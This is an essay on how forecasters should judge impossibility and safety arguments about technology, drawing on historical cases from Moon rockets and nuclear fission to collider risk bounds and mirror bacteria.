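Competent scientists have several times used physics to argue that something was impossible, and somebody did it a few decades later. Their equations were usually correct, but they had found a design limit, which holds for one kind of design, material or method, and mistaken it for a law-based limit, which follows from a well-tested law of nature and holds for every design. A forecaster's main job with an impossibility argument, which claims that a technology cannot exist or cannot do the harm claimed, is to find out which kind of limit it rests on.

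Arthur C. Clarke, one of the three novelists whose predictions Arb scored, divided these mistakes into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see what follows from them (chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions*, 2017). In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from everything known at the time but makes no allowance for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered (next chapter, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke*).

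Clarke's example of failure of nerve is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry a man long distances through the air. Newcomb's article was getting wide publicity at about the time the Wright brothers were fitting a petrol engine to wings. Clarke's example of failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Astronomers were working it out with spectroscopes within half a century of his death.

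A forecaster can guard against Newcomb's mistake by asking people who work on the technology. The only protection against Comte's mistake is to leave some probability for undiscovered facts, since nobody can look them up. Clarke called failure of nerve a kind of cowardice, but several of his cases look more like wrong assumptions about a design, which are easier to check for.

### Two proofs against a Moon rocket

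In 1926 A. W. Bickerton, a professor and popular science writer, used a short energy calculation to argue that reaching the Moon was "basically impossible". To escape the Earth's gravity, an object has to leave at about 7 miles (11.2 kilometres) per second. A gram moving that fast has 15,180 calories of kinetic energy, but a gram of nitroglycerine, which he called "our most violent explosive", holds less than 1,500. The explosive therefore did not hold enough energy to lift even its own mass out of the Earth's gravity.

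Both figures are about right. Clarke objects that kerosene burned with liquid oxygen holds more energy per gram than nitroglycerine, but Bickerton's larger mistake was to assume that the fuel has to escape too. A rocket burns most of its fuel close to the Earth and leaves it there. If each gram of fuel holds a tenth of the energy a gram of payload needs to escape, the rocket has to burn at least ten grams of fuel per gram of payload.

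The rocket equation gives the actual amount. A rocket of mass m that throws out a small mass dm at an exhaust speed v_e gains speed equal to v_e × dm/m. Adding up these gains until the tanks are empty gives

Δv = v_e × ln(m₀/m₁), or equivalently m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/v_e)

where Δv is the total gain in speed, m₀ is the mass at launch and m₁ is the mass that remains once the fuel has gone. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second and a target of 11.2, the mass ratio m₀/m₁ is e^3.73, or about 42. Each kilogram that escapes therefore needs about 41 kilograms of fuel. About a third of the energy ends up in that kilogram and the rest goes into the exhaust. Even Bickerton's own explosive holds enough energy. If all of its 1,500 calories per gram went into the exhaust, the exhaust would leave at about 3.5 kilometres per second and the mass ratio would be about 24.

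A ratio of 42 is still hard to achieve, since the tanks, engines and payload together can make up only 2.4 percent of the launch mass. If tanks and engines account for 10 percent of the mass of each stage, a single-stage rocket cannot reach escape speed even with no payload. A rocket with more stages can, because it drops its empty tanks on the way up. It needs about 270 tons at launch for each ton of payload with two stages, and about 110 with three. A proof from these numbers that no single-stage rocket could escape would be correct, but it would not apply to a rocket with three stages.

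The blogger behind Fabius Maximus adds that Bickerton was discussing a cannon, and Bickerton did write about "shooting at the moon". But his argument also fails for a cannon, because the spent charge doesn't have to travel with the shell. Guns do have a speed limit, because expanding gas can't push a shell faster than the gas itself can move, but that limit isn't part of his argument. Rocketry had also just advanced. According to the editor's note on *That Moon Rocket Proposition* (Goddard, 1921), the American engineer Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in March 1926. It weighed 10 pounds and rose 41 feet.

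The Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell published a more careful argument in January 1941. He calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Two decades later, Clarke put the correct figure at very roughly one ton per pound. The Apollo missions needed only about a quarter of a ton at launch for each pound of capsule that returned.

Clarke found no fault in Campbell's mathematics, but Campbell had chosen a path that wasted energy and an acceleration so low that the rocket used most of its fuel to counter gravity. A rocket whose engines push with 1.1 times its weight, for example, uses ten elevenths of its thrust to hold itself up. Such choices greatly increase the launch mass because, under the rocket equation, mass grows exponentially with the speed required. At a fixed exhaust speed, and ignoring the weight of tanks and engines,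 overestimating the required speed by a factor of just under three raises the launch mass from one ton per pound of payload to a million tons.

Campbell could have found better assumptions in print. London Review of Books' *Operation Backfire* describes a plan published in 1938 by the British Interplanetary Society, a group of enthusiasts that included Clarke. One module would stay in orbit around the Moon while another landed, so the fuel for the trip home would not have to be carried down to the surface and back up. Apollo later worked the same way. During the war Clarke told colleagues that a multistage Moon rocket would be as tall as St Paul's Cathedral, which is within a few feet of the height of the Saturn V that launched Apollo, according to Centauri Dreams' *Clarke* (2013). The match was probably partly luck, but Clarke was at least estimating the size of a sensible design.

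An argument can also assume the right design but misjudge how useful the device would be. In May 1945 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90 percent fuel and so could carry only a tiny payload. He was right, and such a rocket would have been pointless with conventional explosives. But three months later the United States dropped two atomic bombs, showing that a small payload could destroy a city. Clarke estimates that a five-ton bomb needed a rocket of about 200 tons, and Soviet engineers built one.

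### What Rutherford's "moonshine" covered

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". People often quote this as a great mistake. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) gives the fuller wording from the next day's Times, where Rutherford was discussing beams of protons fired at atoms. He said that a single collision might release far more energy than the proton supplied, but that on average nobody could expect to gain energy this way.

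This was correct for proton beams. A proton with half a million electronvolts releases about 17 million when it splits a lithium nucleus, but nearly all the protons miss. In the early experiments roughly one in a hundred million succeeded, so the beam consumed about three million times as much energy as it released. Better accelerators would have helped, but by far less than that factor.

Leo Szilard read about the speech and found a way round the limit that autumn. He imagined an element that would release two neutrons when a neutron split its nucleus. Neutrons have no electric charge, so the nucleus doesn't repel them as it repels protons. The two neutrons could split two more nuclei and release four, and after thirty doublings there would be a billion. Rutherford had assumed in his calculation that the experimenter supplies the energy to start each reaction, but in a chain reaction the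 experimenter has to start only the first.

Szilard had no element that behaved like this. A physicist who knew him recalls on Web of Stories that he tried beryllium and it did not work. Szilard had shown only that Rutherford's limit would not apply if a suitable reaction existed. The fission, or splitting, of uranium turned out to be such a reaction, and a team in Chicago started the first chain reaction in 1942. Clarke called Rutherford's remark a failure of imagination. That description fits Rutherford's general claim, which depended on a fact nobody knew in 1933, but his narrower claim about beams is still true.

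Even after the discovery of fission, the physicist Enrico Fermi doubted that a chain reaction would work. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that he called it a "remote possibility" and, when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent was not remote. Rabi was right to ask for a number, because the practical difference between a 10 percent chance of a new kind of bomb and a one-in-a-million chance is very large.

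### How the critical mass fell from tons to kilograms

A chain reaction dies out if too many neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium before they split another nucleus. The critical mass is the smallest amount of uranium that can sustain the reaction. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin made an early estimate, which ran to tons. No aircraft could have carried a bomb that heavy, so the estimate seemed to rule out fission as an air-dropped weapon.

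Early in 1940 Otto Frisch, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen with pure uranium-235. This isotope (a form of the element with a particular atomic weight) makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. The other 99.3 percent is uranium-238, which does not sustain the kind of chain reaction a bomb needs. Using Peierls's existing formula, they estimated that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 would need about 600 grams. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, told the British government that earlier arguments had "seemed to exclude this possibility" of a bomb but had overlooked the use of pure uranium-235.

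Accounts of Perrin's work differ. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) says Peierls set out to correct Perrin's mistake. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025), which compares several of the period's calculations, finds that Perrin's method was correct and that Peierls did worse when he tried to improve on it. If so, the estimated critical mass fell from tons to grams because Frisch changed the material, and better mathematics had little to do with it.

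The new figure was also wrong. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, more than 75 times as much, and explains that Frisch and Peierls overestimated how readily neutrons split uranium-235. Their conclusion still held, because an aircraft can carry 46 kilograms almost as easily as 600 grams. This is a good reason to check how much error a calculation can tolerate. Rough inputs are enough for an impossibility argument that would hold even if one of them were off by a factor of a thousand, but not for an argument that fails at a factor of two.

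People can go on believing in a limit after others have found a way round it. When the German physicist Werner Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, he doubted that the bomb was nuclear, because he could not imagine that the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) notes that on other occasions he had put the amount needed at anywhere from 10 kilograms to several tons, and that a 1942 report to the German army had estimated 10 to 100 kilograms. According to *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45*, he apparently made no bomb calculation until that August. Within days he had essentially reproduced the one American scientists had made in 1943.

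### Leaving something out can also understate a danger

The same kind of mistake can make a danger look smaller than it is. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen device called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the materials in the device, and this reaction supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were experts who knew the stakes were high, and the physical laws they relied on held.

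Ord and colleagues write that a scientific argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a case, or in the calculation. They count Castle Bravo as a failure of the model. Bickerton's and Campbell's arguments also failed in the model, since Newton's laws were adequate for a Moon rocket and the arithmetic was right. Calculation errors are usually cruder. For instance, NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

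One example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He calculated how long a molten planet would take to cool to its present state, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat. He also assumed that heat moves through the Earth's interior only as it moves through solid rock. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry pointed out that if the hot interior could flow, the Earth could be far older. Geophysicists now think Kelvin's assumption about heat flow was a larger error than leaving out radioactive heat. Perry's objection needed no new physics, so a critic could have found the weak point before anyone discovered radioactivity.

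### Limits that have held

Many limits have survived every attempt to get round them. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines in 1775, and nobody has since built a machine that gives out more energy than it takes in. Conservation of energy applies to the whole machine whatever its parts are, so an inventor cannot escape it by adding magnets or changing the gears.

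The limit on heat engines is nearly as old. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that a heat engine can turn only part of the heat it takes in into work. In modern terms, that part is at most 1 − T_c/T_h, where T_h is the temperature of the heat source and T_c that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 600 °C and cooling water at 20 °C, the maximum is about 66 percent. Engineers have raised efficiency by using hotter steam and gas, but no heat engine has exceeded this limit. A fuel cell makes electricity from a chemical reaction without first turning the energy into heat, so Carnot's formula doesn't apply to it, although other laws of thermodynamics do.

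Claude Shannon's 1948 limit on communication shows how a law-based limit and a design limit can sit in the same equation. A channel can carry at most

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second without errors, where B is the range of frequencies it uses and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A telephone call used a range of about 3,000 hertz. If the signal is 1,000 times stronger than the noise, the maximum is about 30,000 bits per second, and ordinary modems came close to such speeds in the 1990s. Someone could have concluded that a household telephone wire would never carry video. Broadband engineers then sent millions of bits per second through the same copper by using frequencies above the range of the voice. Shannon's formula still held, but the 3,000 hertz had only ever been a choice made by telephone companies.

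Other limits hold but are too far from current technology to matter soon. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that AI companies have used in large numbers, draws about 700 watts and can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. Each operation erases many bits, however, so the actual gap is smaller. If an operation erases a thousand bits, which is a guess, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum. Newer chips are more efficient but still far from the limit.

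If energy per operation halves every two to three years, chips will need roughly 35 to 55 years to close a 240,000-fold gap with Landauer's bound. Engineers will probably meet other obstacles first, such as the energy needed to move data around a chip. The bound therefore rules out very little in a forecast for 2040. It allows scenarios that require a thousandfold improvement in energy efficiency, but not a billionfold one unless the computer avoids erasing information. Researchers have studied such reversible computers for decades, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

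### Testing a claimed limit

The table applies two questions to the cases above: which system did the limit describe, and which assumption carried the argument?

| Claimed limit | System it described | Assumption that carried it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explosive can reach the Moon (Bickerton) | A projectile that takes its fuel with it | The fuel has to escape too | Rockets leave their fuel behind |
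| A million tons per pound (Campbell) | A slow rocket on a wasteful path | No better flight plan exists | Apollo needed about a quarter of a ton |
| No power from atoms (Rutherford) | Proton beams | Someone has to start every reaction | True of beams, false of chain reactions |
| A fission bomb needs tons (Perrin) | Natural uranium | Nobody separates the isotopes | 46 kilograms of uranium-235 |
| Maximum efficiency (Carnot) | Any heat engine | The second law of thermodynamics | Still holds |
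| Minimum heat per erased bit (Landauer) | Any device that erases information | The second law of thermodynamics | Still holds, far below current chips |

The four cases that failed relied on assumptions about what people would build or use, while the two that held relied on a law that applies whatever the design. Such assumptions are often hard to notice when a forecast uses a sound formula. Soon after the first aeroplanes flew, the astronomer William Pickering wrote that the power needed rises with the cube of the speed, so a machine that flew at 40 miles per hour with 30 horsepower would need 470 to reach 100. The cube law is sound for a given aircraft. By the same reckoning, 350 miles per hour would take about 20,000 horsepower, yet the Spitfire exceeded that speed in the late 1930s with about 1,000, because its designers had cut the drag, which Pickering had treated as fixed. He did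 limit his conclusion to "our present devices", a condition readers can easily overlook.

If something in nature already exceeds a claimed limit, that limit cannot be a law of nature, and finding such an example can be faster than any calculation. The birds Newcomb could see were enough to show that a heavy object can fly. The absence of a natural example proves much less, since cars work even though no animal has wheels and an engine.

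A forecaster also has to test the proposed way round a limit, because it usually has conditions of its own. Szilard's chain reaction needed an element that released enough neutrons, and beryllium did not release enough. The bomb Frisch and Peierls proposed required separating uranium isotopes in quantity, which took the United States years and an enormous industrial effort. An advocate who points out that a limit holds only for present designs still has to name a design that gets round it.

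A sceptic who says, for example, that AI could never do most of the world's work because there is not enough electricity has found a design limit rather than a law of nature. Suppose an AI that replaces one worker needs 10 kilowatts, a figure invented for illustration. Replacing 3.5 billion workers would then take 35 terawatts, about ten times the world's average electricity output. But the 10 kilowatts depends on the particular chips and programs used, and a human brain does comparable work on about 20 watts, 500 times less.

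A limit that can be got round may still decide whether a dated forecast is plausible, because that depends on when people get round it. For the AI workers to use only a tenth of present electricity output, their efficiency would have to improve a hundredfold. If their energy use halved every two to three years, that would take roughly 13 to 20 years. Under these assumptions, the sceptic's argument is strong against a scenario set in 2030 but weak against one set in 2050.

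### Famous mistakes are a selected sample

Clarke chose the cases in his two chapters because experts had wrongly called something impossible, so the cases can't show how often such experts are wrong. His first law nevertheless holds that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, "he is very probably wrong". If scientists made 1,000 serious claims of impossibility in a century and 20 of them failed, a book about the 20 could make such claims look unreliable, but the error rate would be only 2 percent. Nobody has compiled a scored record of these claims like those for technology forecasts, and hardly anybody remembers the experts who correctly rejected perpetual motion machines.

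Advocates can use collections of sceptics' mistaken claims to support unrelated forecasts. Erasmatazz's *Future Shock* criticises the futurist Alvin Toffler for ending a chapter of predictions with quotations from sceptics who had been wrong about other inventions. Most of the chapter's predictions, which included weather modification and undersea mining, were badly wrong. Earlier sceptics' mistakes are a reason to examine an impossibility argument closely, but they don't show whether a particular device will work.

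Clarke went further and claimed that anything theoretically possible "will be achieved in practice" if people want it enough. This claim seems hard to refute, because an advocate can blame any failure on a lack of desire, even the failure of the long attempts at weather control.

The quotations need checking too. Rutherford's remark exists in several versions. Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), has "the merest moonshine" but also predicts that the neutron will be a powerful weapon of research, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of imagination. Two days after the speech, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, reported that experiments had shown the hope of atomic energy to be moonshine, and did not mention proton beams. According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford suspected neutrons might release the energy and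 played the idea down because he feared a new weapon. Evidence about private motives is rarely conclusive, but the record shows that the original remark was limited in scope.

Clarke's collection includes Vannevar Bush, who directed American science during the war, because he told the Senate in December 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket with an atomic bomb was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile successfully in August 1957. Nearly twelve years could reasonably count as many, so Bush's forecast was better than its reputation. His advice that Americans could leave such rockets out of their thinking was worse than the forecast.

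## Using nature as evidence of what is possible and what is safe

The birds Newcomb could see were an existence proof, meaning something already in nature or in use that shows a capability is physically possible. Nature can also provide evidence of safety. If a process has happened billions of times without causing a disaster, the risk each time is probably small. But both kinds of evidence apply only to what happens in nature, which may differ from the scenario in important ways.

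### What a fast-growing bacterium proves

Some bacteria can copy themselves in about 20 minutes, so self-replication in under an hour is possible. A cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so after a day of uninterrupted doubling its descendants would weigh about 4,700 tons, and after 44 hours they would weigh about as much as the Earth. But bacteria have existed for more than three billion years without consuming the planet, so they are poor evidence for an all-consuming replicator, a machine that could turn almost everything on Earth into copies of itself.

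The 20-minute figure applies to cells that are warm, wet and surrounded by food they can use with little processing. Growth slows when the food runs short or waste builds up. Other microbes live on minerals deep in rock, but they may take years or longer to divide, and no known microbe copies itself quickly there. Separate examples don't show that one organism or machine could combine the capabilities. A cheetah can run at about 100 kilometres per hour and a blue whale can weigh more than 100 tons, but no 100-ton animal runs at that speed. Some cells copy themselves quickly, but an all-consuming replicator would also have to use almost any material, find energy wherever it went and survive outdoors, and nothing is known to do all four.

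An advocate can reply that evolution has produced only part of what people could design. It changes existing organisms in small steps, and the organisms at each step have to leave enough offspring, so it can't start again from a new design. The lack of a natural example is therefore weak evidence that a machine is impossible, as it was for cars.

A capability's absence from nature is stronger evidence that it is hard to achieve if evolution would have favoured it. Birds would have gained no reproductive advantage from carrying hundreds of passengers, so the absence of such birds is little evidence against airliners. But an organism that could copy itself quickly from whatever materials were nearby would have had an enormous advantage, and natural selection has had billions of years and vast numbers of microbes to produce one. Its absence suggests that combining speed with such flexibility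 about materials is hard, at least for cells made of proteins and water. Advocates of molecular machines, who often cite the cell as a working example, therefore need a reason to think a designer would succeed where evolution has not.

### Cosmic rays as a safety test for colliders

The most careful use of nature as evidence of safety comes from work on particle colliders. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek remarked that the collider might conceivably produce strangelets, lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but questions about safety then spread through the media, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on the collider disputes. Wilczek and three other physicists wrote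 the safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000).

They considered three feared outcomes. The first was a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but they calculated that gravity in the collisions would be at least 10²² times too weak to form one. The second was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision might tip it into a more stable one, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The third was a strangelet that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

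Theory alone could not firmly exclude vacuum decay, so the team turned to cosmic rays, atomic nuclei that cross space at close to the speed of light and sometimes collide. If N natural collisions have caused no disaster, the probability of disaster per collision is probably below about 3/N, because a higher probability would have caused at least one disaster with 95 percent likelihood. Jaffe and colleagues used the simpler figure of 1/N. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹, so the risk over its lifetime was at most

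(2 × 10¹¹) / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

This figure is for iron nuclei. Gold is about 100,000 times rarer in cosmic rays, and a gold-gold collision involves two gold nuclei, so the bound for gold is about ten billion times weaker, or 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

For a strangelet to be dangerous, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to matter, collisions would have to produce those lumps, and the lumps would need a negative charge. Positively charged lumps would repel atomic nuclei, which are also positive. The team thought each condition unlikely. They also pointed to the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from fast iron nuclei. These hit iron nuclei on its surface about 6 × 10¹⁰ times per second, or about 10²⁸ times in five billion years, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

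However, a cosmic ray hitting the Moon differs from a collision in RHIC, where two nuclei meet head-on at equal speeds and whatever they produce can be almost at rest. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one and the product keeps moving fast, so a strangelet might break up before it stopped. In a separate analysis, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy per thousand years, which limits how many strangelets such collisions can produce. But this limit doesn't apply if strangelets last longer than about a ten-millionth of a second, possibly long enough to do damage in a laboratory, but decay before they reach a star.

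Jaffe and colleagues replied that assumptions chosen to defeat the bounds do not make strangelets more likely, and that they relied mainly on the theoretical arguments. This is reasonable, but the Moon's survival then supports the theory of strangelets only if some of that theory is already assumed, so the two lines of argument are not independent.

### Kent's objection to the early risk bounds

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) accepted that the theoretical arguments were generally convincing, but thought the empirical bounds were far too weak to reassure anyone by themselves. He multiplied each bound by the six billion people then alive.

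| Evidence | Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Observed supernovae, rapid destruction of Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

Kent argued that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He also found plain errors. Dar and colleagues had concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their bound on the risk was 2 × 10⁻⁸ for every ten years, which adds up to 1 over 50 million such periods. Their bound therefore did not rule out near-certain destruction at some point during the run. In the first version of its review, the Brookhaven team had said that a bound of about 10⁻⁴ left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism the team removed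 such wording and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. According to Kent's earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), the team also conceded in the revision that strangelets with unfortunate properties could invalidate every empirical bound. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version.

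The figures are upper bounds, and the true risk may well be zero. A weak bound means only that nature's record gives little reassurance, so the reassurance has to come from elsewhere. People have sometimes given estimates with even less support. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent found no calculation that could have produced such a number, and the physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made it up.

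Kent took his standard for acceptable risk from British rules for nuclear waste, which limited the risk of an accident that might kill about five people to one in a million per year. For an accident that would kill everyone on Earth, the equivalent limit is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, before counting future generations. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply a tiny probability by the world's population. But officials need some way to compare rare disasters with common accidents, and expected deaths are the usual starting point. Kent conceded that an experiment's benefits might justify a looser limit, but its supporters should then argue that the risk is worth taking and stop calling it negligible.

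### How old stars closed the gap for black holes

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the Brookhaven team's reassurance about black holes soon needed replacing. The 1999 review had said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. In 2001 theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, might do so under certain assumptions. These include extra dimensions of space, which could make gravity much stronger over very short distances. A 2003 CERN report answered that tiny black holes would evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed this process, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it.

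Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assumed that black holes do not evaporate, although they thought this almost certainly false. Cosmic rays would then have been making stable black holes on Earth for billions of years. However, if a cosmic ray hit a stationary particle hard enough to make the heaviest black hole the LHC could produce, the black hole would leave at about 99.999999 percent of the speed of light. A charged black hole would lose energy as it passed through matter, so the Earth would stop the lighter ones and the Sun the heavier ones, but a neutral one would probably pass through both. Some black holes made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay in the Earth, so the Earth's survival is not evidence that neutral ones are safe.

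White dwarfs are burnt-out stars with roughly the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth, and neutron stars are far denser. Giddings and Mangano calculated that such stars could stop even fast, neutral black holes, which would then consume the star from inside. They found that a black hole's growth inside such a star, like its growth inside the Earth, depends on the crossover radius, the distance beyond which gravity follows the familiar inverse-square law.

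If the crossover radius is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole in the Earth would take longer to become dangerous than the Sun's remaining lifetime. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs or neutron stars known to be around a billion years old or more. Because the two ranges overlap, no value of the crossover radius leaves the Earth in danger. For example, with a single extra dimension of the largest permitted size, a black hole could consume the Earth quickly, but then no white dwarf of about the Sun's mass could have lasted more than a few thousand years.

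Where they were uncertain, Giddings and Mangano chose the assumption least favourable to safety, such as the fastest black hole growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star. They also accounted for magnetic fields, which can make cosmic rays lose energy before they reach a dense star. They chose white dwarfs with weak fields, and neutron stars with an ordinary star orbiting close by. Cosmic rays can hit this companion and make neutral black holes, which then fly into the neutron star unaffected by its field.

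Johnson is uneasy about how the safety case kept changing and who made it. Mangano worked at CERN and Giddings was expecting a visiting post there, and the CERN theorist John Ellis later called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". These are good reasons to want outside checks, particularly as few people can follow the calculation. The safety case did improve, though, because the 2008 argument no longer needed Hawking radiation to be real, as the 2003 argument had. Ord and colleagues stress that an estimate of a tiny risk still depends on the argument behind it being sound.

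### We could not have observed the Earth's destruction

The Earth's survival through years of LHC operation does not by itself show that the collider is safe, because nobody would be alive to observe the opposite outcome. Suppose that a million planets develop life and that catastrophes destroy all but one of them over four billion years. Observers on the surviving planet would find no such catastrophe in its past and wrongly conclude that they are rare. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) extends this reasoning to natural disasters such as impacts, and argues that the Earth's record cannot show how important they are on habitable planets in general.

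Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that earlier bounds had ignored this survivor problem. One remedy is to look at objects whose destruction we would have survived, such as the other planets in the solar system, which still have normal masses, and the many stars that are more than ten billion years old. The white dwarfs that Giddings and Mangano used are the same kind of evidence.

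This remedy fails for vacuum decay. It travels at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy a distant star and survive to count the loss. The 10⁴⁷ collisions that Hut and Rees counted are therefore much less reassuring than they look. Tegmark and Bostrom turned instead to the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would have lasted that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. If f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, and τ is the average time before a region is destroyed, the formation dates that observers find should follow

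f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

If τ were one billion years, a region would be about 60 times less likely to survive to 9.1 billion years than to 5 billion, so it would be surprising to find ourselves on a planet as young as the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once per billion years. Using Jaffe and colleagues' claim that natural collisions would trigger disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders, they put the annual risk from colliders below 10⁻¹².

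Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputes both steps of that argument. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. If such disasters happen at a constant rate, an old planet and a young one have the same chance of surviving their first four billion years, so the formation date is not evidence of the rate. The argument works only for a disaster that would also prevent later planets from forming. Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent in their extended paper for spotting loopholes in the first version, and they rely on the Earth's date mainly for vacuum decay, which plausibly meets that condition. Kent's objection to the collider figure is harder to answer. He wrote that, under the most cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven review supports a factor of 10 instead of 1,000, which would weaken the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ per year. Even the original bound of 10⁻¹² is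 a thousand times the limit he had derived from the rules on nuclear waste.

Tegmark and Bostrom also say that their bound does not generally cover disasters that become possible only with certain technologies, such as nuclear war, engineered microbes or nanotechnology. Colliders are an exception because cosmic rays cause very similar collisions in nature. A forecaster can use nature as evidence that another technology is safe only if a natural process matches it, and often none does.

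### Mirror bacteria have a working model but no safety record

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, but mirror-image molecules react with each other almost exactly as the originals do, so ordinary bacteria are close to proof that such a cell could function if it had suitable food.

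In December 2024 Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned against creating mirror bacteria. The 38 authors, from nine countries, included some who had once hoped to make such organisms. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. The authors feared that these defences might largely fail against mirror bacteria, which could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. JCVI, an American genomics institute, said in an accompanying announcement that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and that no threat was imminent. Two of the authors later wrote in Think Global Health that it was 10 to 30 years away.

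It is much less certain that mirror bacteria would be dangerous than that they are possible. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that they would find less food they could use. British government science advisers observed that the reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacteria to infect ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article from kz24.news. IFLScience reports that Michael Kay, a biochemist and co-author, told reporters there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

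Natural evidence does little to reduce this uncertainty. Physicists assessing colliders could point to 10²⁸ collisions on the Moon and argue about how closely they matched those in a collider. Mirror bacteria have no known natural trials from which to calculate an upper bound on the risk. Their absence from nature is also not evidence that they would fail, because evolution had no series of small steps leading to them. An ordinary cell that reversed one kind of molecule would probably stop working long before it had reversed the rest.

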